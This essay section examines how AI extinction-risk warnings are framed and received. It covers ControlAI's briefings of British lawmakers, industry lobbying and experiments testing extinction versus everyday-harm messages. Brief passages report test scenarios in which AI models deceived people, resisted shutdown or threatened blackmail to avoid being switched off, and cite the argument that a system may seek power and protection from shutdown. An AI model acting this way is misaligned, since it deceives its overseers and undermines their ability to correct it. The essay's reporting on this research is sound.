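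The essay's title spread well, partly because it is short. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend new work, called it a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase". The reviewer also stressed that the argument is not a case against laws on present harms such as deepfakes. In May 2026, the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) was still whether AI is normal.

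The short title also caused misunderstandings, much as short warnings do. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology after the essay. They had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that they are not AI sceptics. Interest had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently among readers who found the model disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology improves quickly.

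One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but like the charge that executives gain from fear, it is a claim about motive and doesn't refute the argument it targets.

### The label "doomer"

Opponents, journalists and sometimes sympathisers call people who warn about extinction "doomers". Hanna and Bender wrote that "AI doomers" cite junk science from company laboratories to direct attention to a fantasy. Thompson contrasted the essay's position with the views of "boosters and doomers".

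The label "doomer" works as a counter-frame because it describes a speaker's temperament instead of their claim. A listener who is told the speaker is a doomer expects gloom, and may attribute the argument to that gloom. García Martínez's list of signatories has the opposite effect. Price calls it a danger sign when people disrespect a messenger because they dislike the message.

"Doomer" also covers very different views. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who agrees with that estimate expects humanity to survive, yet critics may call her a doomer along with someone who thinks extinction is almost certain. Pairing the word with "booster" makes anyone between the two look moderate. Hanna and Bender's usage also links doomers to the AI companies, although many people called doomers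 want the companies to stop.

The people giving the warnings helped create this problem. Many of them call their estimate of the risk "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", and journalists and senators have used "doomsday" as a neutral term for the subject.

How much the label "doomer" hurts the people it is applied to is unclear. An experimenter could give two groups the same article, credited to "an AI doomer" in one version and "an AI researcher" in the other, and compare how many readers in each group could restate the argument. Until someone does, speakers can only guess at the best response. One option is to state an estimate early, since "I think there is a one in twenty chance" doesn't sound like a prophecy of doom, though listeners will then want to know where the number comes from.

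## 2024 to 2026: briefing lawmakers one office at a time

In late 2024 ControlAI began explaining AI risk to British legislators in person, usually one at a time. This is slower than publishing a statement, but it lets the speaker answer objections, such as accusations of hype, as they come up. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of the legislators in her sample, 42% were from the House of Commons, 35% from the House of Lords, and 22% from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

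### Why legislators need to hear it again

Besides having few staff to look into AI, these legislators receive more letters and emails than they can answer. García Martínez wrote repeatedly to people who had not replied. She says nobody was angry and some thanked her. Getting an answer often depended on her message being near the top of the inbox at a convenient moment, so she could infer little about a legislator's interest from silence.

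Members of the US Congress have larger staffs, but many of their offices knew little about AI either. García Martínez quotes the director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington campaign group, who uses the name Mass_Driver online. In December 2024 he met with at least five offices, some of them belonging to members of the Judiciary Committee, that were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later his group met a representative who did not know that people can't simply look inside a language model and read how it works.

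Legislators who have understood the argument may soon lose their seats. Just over half of the MPs elected in July 2024 had never sat in the Commons before. The Conservative Environment Network, which had spent years recruiting Conservative MPs, shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after that election, according to an evaluation of ControlAI by lgonza and a co-author. ControlAI had about 46 supporters in the Commons in May 2026. If it lost them at the same rate, about 17 would remain, but the real loss would probably be smaller because ControlAI recruits from several parties, while the network recruited from one that lost badly. Peers don't face elections, so a briefing in the House of Lords may stay useful for longer.

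Elections also change who controls the agenda. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of Congress. New people will therefore chair the committees that decide which bills get a hearing, and some may never have heard the argument.

### Inside a briefing

A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attend. They begin with the names on the May 2023 statement. Some parliamentarians are surprised or uneasy that the heads of AI companies signed it, and García Martínez tells them she felt the same. She says she then asked herself what was driving the concern, which turns the conversation to the reasons for it.

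Next she explains that developers train AI systems rather than write them line by line. She quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed on a podcast that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. The figure is memorable but hard to interpret, because nobody has defined what understanding 100% would mean. She adds that, in addition to tools, companies are now building agents that act on their own.

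Her example of misbehaviour is a video of less than two minutes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a system to deceive people or resist shutdown. A careful briefer would add that these experiments were artificial and that the researchers often told the models to reach a goal "at all costs". A legislator who leaves this out when repeating the story may look foolish if a sceptical colleague brings it up.

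García Martínez then asks why AI should be different from other industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load, drug companies must run trials in several phases, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. A critic can reply that AI is unlike these products, or that the rules for them are too strict.

Another weakness of the comparison is that engineers know how to test a bridge, but there is no agreed test of whether people could control a superintelligence. One legislator might conclude that companies should not build a superintelligence until such a test exists, while another might conclude that regulators would have nothing to enforce. Approval before release would also come too late if a system escaped while its developers were still testing it.

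The meeting ends with a request that the lawmaker sign a statement of three short paragraphs. Signatories note the May 2023 warning about extinction and add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also say that Britain can manage the risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible actions earlier in the meeting, so that the listener doesn't leave having heard only about a very large problem. She gives every party the same message, partly because people notice when a speaker tells their colleagues something different. She had expected reactions to depend on party, but found that personal background, such as a degree in computer science, work on environmental problems or a child with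 a job in technology, mattered more.

### From the first signature to 125

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and their staff, they said nobody would sign it because it used the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians eventually signed. This is one of the campaign's more solid results, because the signatures are public and the prediction was wrong regardless of why people signed.

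ControlAI was trying to make it common knowledge in Parliament which members were worried. García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win because nobody else had yet taken the risk. From about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, support grew with the number of briefings. After that, supporters introduced colleagues to ControlAI, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new signature took less work.

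| Date | Supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24 (a third of just over 70 people briefed) | García Martínez |
| December 2025 | Over 100 | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 110 | Andrea |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |

The January figure comes from ControlAI's head, writing on LessWrong as Andrea (2026). The first row is an estimate and leaves out anyone who signed without a briefing.

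These numbers fit García Martínez's account of faster growth until the end of 2025. The campaign gained roughly ten supporters a month between May and December. From December to early May it gained only about five a month, although she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". By then ControlAI was also asking supporters to speak in public and back a ban, which may have taken effort away from recruiting new ones. It may also have run short of members who were easy to persuade.

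García Martínez acknowledges that in 2025 sexualised deepfakes also made some parliamentarians doubt whether existing laws were adequate, and that visible progress in AI made the issue feel more immediate. These changes could have increased support even if no supporter had spoken to a colleague.

### One in three or one in two

ControlAI's reported success rate rose from a third to about a half in roughly a year. The two figures cover different periods and slightly different groups of people.

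| Source | Period | People counted | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| García Martínez, first account | Late 2024 to mid-May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers she met | 1 in 3 |
| Andrea | December 2024 to January 2026 | UK lawmakers ControlAI briefed | About 1 in 2 |
| lgonza | To 5 May 2026 | Politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support it | 48.5% |

All three figures can be right, because each later one includes the earlier meetings. A third of 70 is about 23 signatures. By February 2026, García Martínez had briefed 126 parliamentarians directly, and the other 14 meetings were with staff alone. If 48.5% of the 126 signed, that makes about 61 signatures, or 38 more than in May 2025. If all 38 came from the 56 parliamentarians she met after May, about two in three of that group signed. Some probably came from people she had met earlier, which would make the later group's rate lower.

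The rate rose, although one would expect it to fall over the course of a campaign because sympathetic legislators are likely to accept meetings first. Early signatures may well have reassured later signatories, as García Martínez believes, but better briefings and more worrying news would also have raised the rate.

The 48.5% also excludes everyone who signed without a meeting or before it began. ControlAI reported slightly more than 160 meetings by May 2026. If each was with a different politician, about 78 of the 125 signatures came from these meetings and about 47 did not. lgonza and the co-author attribute only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. More than a third of the supporters may have signed without first hearing the explanation, perhaps because a colleague had already signed. That would be a success for the common-knowledge strategy, but fewer legislators would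 understand the argument than the number of signatures suggests.

### How much a signature is worth

García Martínez's briefings had reached fewer than one in ten of Westminster's roughly 1,400 members by February 2026. The members who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were probably more curious than those who ignored her emails, so the success rate can't be applied to the rest of Parliament. ControlAI also had no comparison group, so no one knows how many of those she met would have supported the campaign without a meeting.

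ControlAI could have created a comparison group with little extra work. Andrea says that it wrote to all UK lawmakers. If it had contacted them in random order, it could have checked after six months whether those it approached first had raised loss of control in Parliament more often than those it had not yet emailed.

A signature also commits a legislator to less than it seems to. The sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, and the demand is for something the government had already promised. A Labour MP could sign without defying the party or supporting a ban, and none of the signatories had to vote.

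ControlAI asked for more in September 2026, when it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers urged Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to back a legal ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. By May, 93 members of the two Westminster chambers had signed the milder statement. The two lists may not contain the same people, and a summer of AI incidents came between them, but the small drop suggests that many supporters held stronger views than the first statement required.

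The evaluation by lgonza and the co-author provides only limited independent confirmation. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and still belong to. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on the draft. The evaluators disclose these ties. On its website, Torchbearer Community takes credit for 140,000 messages to lawmakers, sent "along with ControlAI".

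They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest and most resource-efficient they had found, though that depends on the measure. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI won in 16 months. It had a far easier start, since 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. Friends of the Earth needed three and a half years and well over 100 staff for its Big Ask campaign, but it ended with the Climate Change Act.

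ControlAI did all this with about three people briefing politicians, few of whom knew the subject. It has begun to repeat the method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and Parliament held hearings on superintelligence. The British results are therefore less likely to have depended on García Martínez's personal skill, though the Canadian figures also come from ControlAI.

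### What followed in Parliament

MPs began to raise the subject in the chamber. The MP who opened a Commons debate on 10 December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for helping with preparations (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so ControlAI was not solely responsible for what MPs said that winter.

Two debates in the House of Lords followed in January 2026. In the second, the former Northern Irish first minister Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI and took the two debates within a month as a sign of growing concern, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). But lgonza and the co-author credit ControlAI with leading the effort behind both, so the number of debates partly reflects the campaign's own effort.

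The speeches are better evidence because they show whether members could make the case in their own words. In the 29 January debate on an international moratorium, Lord Strasburger said a system might seek power because it could learn that "gaining resources, influence and protection from shutdown" helps it reach its goals (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This accurately describes the fourth of the six steps. But he also described misaligned systems as ones "whose goals have been changed", which misses the third step's concern that a system's goals may have been wrong from the start.

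The Bishop of Hereford was less accurate. He said early examples of "super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers to avoid being switched off, but the models in such experiments were ordinary AI systems of the time in test scenarios. A minister who knew this could have dismissed the warning by correcting the example.

Members also added their own arguments. Lord Hunt, who had called the debate, cited Baroness Harding's point about embryo research. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos after 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two. Harding thought that settling the moral question early had later helped British research. The example is familiar to peers and answers the objection that it is too soon to make rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

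Some speakers took the danger seriously but rejected a moratorium as impractical. Baroness Neville-Jones called one highly desirable but not possible in the short term, because she did not expect the United States to regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at two research institutes and thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted a consultation on regulation and asked whether the law should force companies to open their models to safety tests. Explaining the six steps again would not have answered either of them, because neither doubted the risk.

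The government was unmoved, and a minister replied that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). In March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, and a cross-party group of colleagues proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of such a "kill switch" (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

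On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). The government declined to back the ban but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Two years of briefings had led to a bill but had not changed any law.

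### Blank stares in Washington

The Center for AI Policy had much less success when it raised similar ideas in the US Congress. Around the time of the 2024 dispute over a California AI safety bill, the group said that mentioning a ban or pause on superintelligence research to congressional staff tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

Asked what might change this, the group stressed that it could only speculate. It thought a blanket American moratorium would need protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, though a smaller movement might be enough with credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would all join. It thought sincere testimony from the industry would also help, but staff had become sceptical when large companies came to Washington to discuss the need for regulation, and most of those companies had since reversed their positions.

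The two campaigns asked for different things in countries with different stakes, so their results don't necessarily show that ControlAI explained the risk better or that British legislators are more open-minded. The center's staff were proposing a ban or pause, while ControlAI first asked for regulation that the government had promised and turned to a ban once members knew the subject. An American legislator can also believe that a pause would give China the lead, whereas Britain has no comparable lead to lose.

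The groups also talked to different people. Nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings included a parliamentarian. When ControlAI began working in Washington, it too met mostly staff. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices. A staffer has to tell a busy member what to do about a problem, so a proposal with no chance of passing gives the staffer a reason to end the meeting.

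By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Both chambers sent their versions to committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Policy's experience therefore no longer describes every office. But the proposal followed a summer of accidents and a widely reported resignation, so it is weak evidence that private briefings had changed minds.

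### The other side's lobbyists

Technology companies can afford many more meetings. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists working for four of them in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. García Martínez writes that investors and companies were also preparing to spend up to $200 million through two political action committees before the 2026 elections, to unseat politicians they considered not supportive enough of AI.

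In Britain, lgonza and a co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry had 8.7 meetings for every one that other groups had. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

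These counts exaggerate how much lobbying opposes the warning. Amazon's lobbyists also work on taxes, deliveries and competition law, and a minister may meet Google about a new data centre without discussing loss of control. The British comparison is also uneven because ControlAI mostly approaches backbenchers, while the companies mostly approach ministers. The evaluators concede this and add that meeting companies is part of a minister's job.

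The difference in access still matters because ministers decide which bills get time in Parliament, and they hear regularly from companies that want investment and light rules. A backbencher who hears from ControlAI once may hear from those companies several times before voting. If the most recent argument counts most with people who pay little attention, as Chong and Druckman found, one briefing does little to counter the lobbying that follows.

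### Arguing from national security

ControlAI and its supporters increasingly present superintelligence as a threat to national security. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, Lord Fairfax based his question for the first Lords debate on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Peers who would ignore a campaign group may listen to the head of MI5. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argues that governments racing for military advantage could lose control of their own military systems.

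Sobel's bill uses the same framing in its definition. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or disable the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Legislators can use this definition without deciding what intelligence is or whether machines have goals of their own. But nobody can be sure a system fits the definition until it is built, so the bill would also restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to such a system.

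The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the shift to national security lowers the threshold for government action. Once defence and security agencies are involved, policymakers accept higher economic costs and put less trust in voluntary promises. This is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece, and the British government had just refused to support the ban.

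Framing AI as a security issue can also favour faster development. In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Both looked like a retreat from the concerns raised at the Bletchley summit.

The British change mattered less for loss of control than it appeared to. At a security conference in Munich that month, Peter Kyle, the minister responsible for the institute, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". García Martínez quotes this speech in her briefings because a minister's words are hard for members of his own party to dismiss. The institute did give up work on bias and free speech, so people worried about discrimination had more reason to object to the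 new name than people worried about extinction.

Campaigners who use the security framing have to address China. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI founder Miotti answers that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, so an American ban must come with international agreements and ways to deter other states. He also quotes Vance later telling AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". A politician can evidently want to win a race in AI and still oppose building superintelligence. But Miotti's answer works only on people who already accept that nobody could control such a system. Those who think the winner would control it will see the same facts as a reason to build it sooner.

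On 30 November 2026 Burnham gave campaigners part of what they wanted. The September letter had asked him to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. He told a committee of MPs that AI could soon advance beyond people's ability to control it, and that controlling it would be the main goal of the presidency, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, including independent checks on developers, but no ban.

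Burnham said his concern came from the AI Security Institute and from conversations with the heads of AI laboratories. This bears on a dispute among people who share ControlAI's worries. In a discussion of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, one critic thought it was still unclear whether demanding an immediate moratorium achieves more than building support for the institute and for better tests of AI models. Burnham's account supports the case for building up the institute, although he might have paid less attention to its warning if dozens of MPs and peers had not already been asking him to act.

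## 2025 and 2026: testing extinction warnings against everyday harms

Campaigners who believe AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to tell the public. Some state the warning bluntly, while others start with harms to jobs and children because they expect talk of extinction to put most people off. Several groups have tested such messages since 2025, and some results seem to favour each side.

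### The blunt version

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is a superintelligence. Unlike "AI could kill everyone", the six-word title contains a condition, so readers can infer that Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build one. The title doesn't explain why everyone would die.

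A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The 22-word statement of 2023 had warned of a danger but called for almost no action. The new statement mentions extinction only in its preamble, alongside economic and national security concerns.

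The main argument for bluntness is that the remedy has to fit the danger. People who have heard only that AI threatens jobs may reasonably favour retraining schemes or a new tax. They will find a worldwide ban absurd, whereas people who believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone will find it proportionate, though perhaps impractical. Candour also matters because a listener who later learns that a campaigner never mentioned her real worry may stop trusting her.

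### Jobs and children first

Trippenbach and colleagues argued the opposite in November 2025. Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. He and his co-authors take the danger of extinction seriously, but they single out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a message that catches people's attention and then loses it.

They draw partly on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 60% were concerned about relationships between people and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that their child might develop a romantic relationship with an AI.

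But Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about loss of control. When pollsters ask about one worry at a time, people seem about as concerned about losing control of AI as about losing jobs to it, so campaigners can't use a poll like this to decide which subject to lead with.

So on 20 and 21 October 2025 they ran a test that forced people to choose. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or *MaxDiff*. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

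The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it. As an invented example, suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
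| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

In the real test, jobs ranked as the most persuasive theme, children second and existential risk last. Weapons did modestly well. Inequality, mental health and existential risk were among the themes people more often picked as least persuasive. The three messages about children scored similarly, so the subject seems to work regardless of wording.

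The method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message from 1 to 10, since a generous respondent could give all 18 a nine. But its scores are only relative, and those in the invented table would add up to zero whatever the messages were. Even if all four messages had persuaded every reader to write to a senator, respondents would still have had to pick one as the least compelling. If two messages about technical standards for data labelling had replaced the ones about jobs and children, the extinction message might well have come first. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a message fails to persuade people or puts them off.

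The test also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or acted. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but people are often poor judges of what would move them to act. The team's focus groups give a reason to doubt that jobs, the winning theme, would have this effect. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that leads with jobs may therefore hold people's attention but lead them to retrain rather than act politically.

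An average can also hide a divided audience. A message that 45 people in 100 find the most compelling and 45 find the least compelling scores zero, the same as a message that nobody picks either way. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed letter-writers would much prefer the first message. Existential risk messages scored below zero, so more people disliked them than liked them, but a small campaign may care more about how many people liked them than about the average.

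With only three messages per theme, a single message can make a large difference to a theme's result. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. Stronger messages about extinction might also have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than message style.

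The abstract of their paper overstates one result by describing existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last for most other groups. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to those about inequality.

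### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to *terror management theory*, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and cling to what they already believe. Someone who reads that everyone will die may therefore dismiss the claim just because it is unpleasant.

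The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person one hour, and the length of these tasks doubles every four months. After three years it could do tasks that take 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Somebody who expects it to gain one hour every four months would predict ten hours, and would think a forecast of superintelligence within a few years sounds like fantasy.

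The third is that people remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people have worried about a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so people imagine one using films like *Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

Search data gives the third explanation some support. In August 2025 newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot, and on the lawsuit that followed. Worldwide searches about AI and suicide rose sharply. Searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero through the public warnings of 2023, rose as well. One death that any parent could imagine apparently led more people to look up regulation than the signatures of the most famous scientists in the field had done. (It was also a news story about a court case, which naturally raises the question of what the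 law requires.)

Trippenbach and colleagues say they inferred all three explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that these apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear attack on the United States and affected public opinion about nuclear weapons. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War, so nuclear destruction was not abstract to them. This answers the objection to the third explanation but not to the first, which predicts that a film about mass death would send viewers into denial however familiar the bombs were.

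In a footnote they go further and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with messages about existential risk. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people took the risk more seriously after reading such messages, including one that Georgiadis ran in 2022 and three by Hoes and Gilardi.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk about the book at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

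Just before and just after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or some similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if the companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them gave the same answer as before.

| How much they had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
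|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing.) The groups gave similar estimates before the talk, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs as the others did. None of the ten experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, which is too few to conclude that such events make experts less worried.

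The pattern is consistent with newcomers learning steps of the argument they had not met before, but also with newcomers simply being easier to persuade. If they were, a confident sceptic with an hour on the same stage might have moved them the other way. Newcomers also became surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had gained clarity, but it could equally be that an hour with a good speaker makes people confident about a subject they still know little about.

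The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with this title, and 93% of respondents agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction before the talk began, compared with 70% of American voters in the 2023 poll. Only 25 of the 89 respondents were students, staff or academics at the university. About 180 people attended, so the results leave out roughly half of them. Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper and gave the talk, and attendees may have felt some pressure to give the answer he had argued for, even in an anonymous poll.

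Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. They also did not survey anyone again, so the rise may have faded, as the effect of the op-eds did. The rise was no larger than the one Georgiadis measured after people saw a single news item, although her participants started from a much lower estimate and answered a different question.

The Harvard result counts against the idea that people can't bear to hear the blunt message. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, none came away less worried. But the result doesn't show that the message works on the public.

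### Fear and a credible remedy

Researchers who study health campaigns have a more specific theory of when frightening messages backfire. In 1992 the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that people judge such messages in two stages. They first ask whether the threat is serious and could affect them, and ignore the message if they think not. If they are frightened, they ask whether there is an effective remedy they could carry out. They try to reduce the danger if they see one, and otherwise try to reduce their fear, for example by deciding that the message is exaggerated.

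A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can respond by quitting, but warnings about AI offer readers no such obvious remedy. Readers can't make AI safe themselves, and signing a petition seems inadequate against the threat of extinction. The blunt campaigners propose an international ban, but that only helps if the audience thinks a ban could work. According to Witte's theory, a listener who finds the danger convincing and the ban unenforceable is most likely to go into denial.

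Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, came closest to testing this for AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth read none, as a comparison. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

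The frightening article raised people's assessment of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the comparison group. Its readers were a third as likely as the comparison group to call the risk "extremely low". The article also raised support most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

By contrast, all three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three were small enough to be chance. Fear made people more likely to support regulation, but readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible, which seems to have made up for their being less afraid. This fits Witte's second stage quite well.

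Readers of the frightening article were more worried than the comparison group, more in favour of regulation, and somewhat more inclined to read and talk about AI risk over the next six months. The hopeful article also made readers more inclined to read and talk about it. The frightening article's effects don't fit the prediction that fear without a remedy backfires. Perhaps its readers saw regulation as a remedy without anyone suggesting it, or perhaps one article is too mild to send anyone into denial.

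Johanna asks readers to interpret her results with caution, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had one summer for the work. Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, also asked whether some other property of the articles could explain the differences, since she used only one article for each emotion. An automatic summary on the forum where she posted the results overstated them with the claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

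Some professional advice is consistent with her finding about hope. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that communicators move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people could design AI to serve the public. It is mostly about bias and marginalised communities. A campaigner who wants superintelligence banned can follow only the first half of the advice, by saying that the harm is avoidable.

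### What a text can change

Other experiments show that a few minutes of reading can change people's views on AI, though not all show a change in views on losing control of it.

In May 2024 researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 3,165 Americans a short definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of about 400 words. One article praised AI's effects on health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other criticised them. The articles changed what people believed about AI and how much they supported developing it. An earlier American experiment that used single-sentence messages found much smaller effects. In that experiment, support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no message and 55% among those who read that AI might spell the end of humanity.

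One experiment used a 400-word article about everyday harms, and the other used a single sentence about the end of humanity. The article's larger effect could come from its length, which would agree with the Observatory's impression that longer articles worked better, or from its subject. Supporters of either camp could therefore cite the comparison as evidence for their side.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans answer questions before and after reading a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. There was very strong evidence that participants came to see AI's effect on society less positively and to trust safety testing less. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about losing control of AI changed, even though the articles were much more about that. The questions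 about control differed before and after the reading, which may have blurred a real change. Still, a text can evidently lower people's opinion of AI without clearly persuading them of its main conclusion.

The experiment was mainly designed to test wording that makes AI sound human, such as the claim that nobody understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Another 718 people read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, with or without such wording. The wording made almost no difference to their views, including on how responsible developers are for harm. This result bears on the 2023 complaint from Gebru and her co-authors that talk of "digital minds" shifts responsibility from companies to machines. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to such language could still have an effect that a single session does not.

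In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson compared four short explanations of the danger, each with 25 readers. One reported that experts were worried, one explained instrumental convergence, one used an analogy about an eight-year-old, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Readers then rated how much the text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

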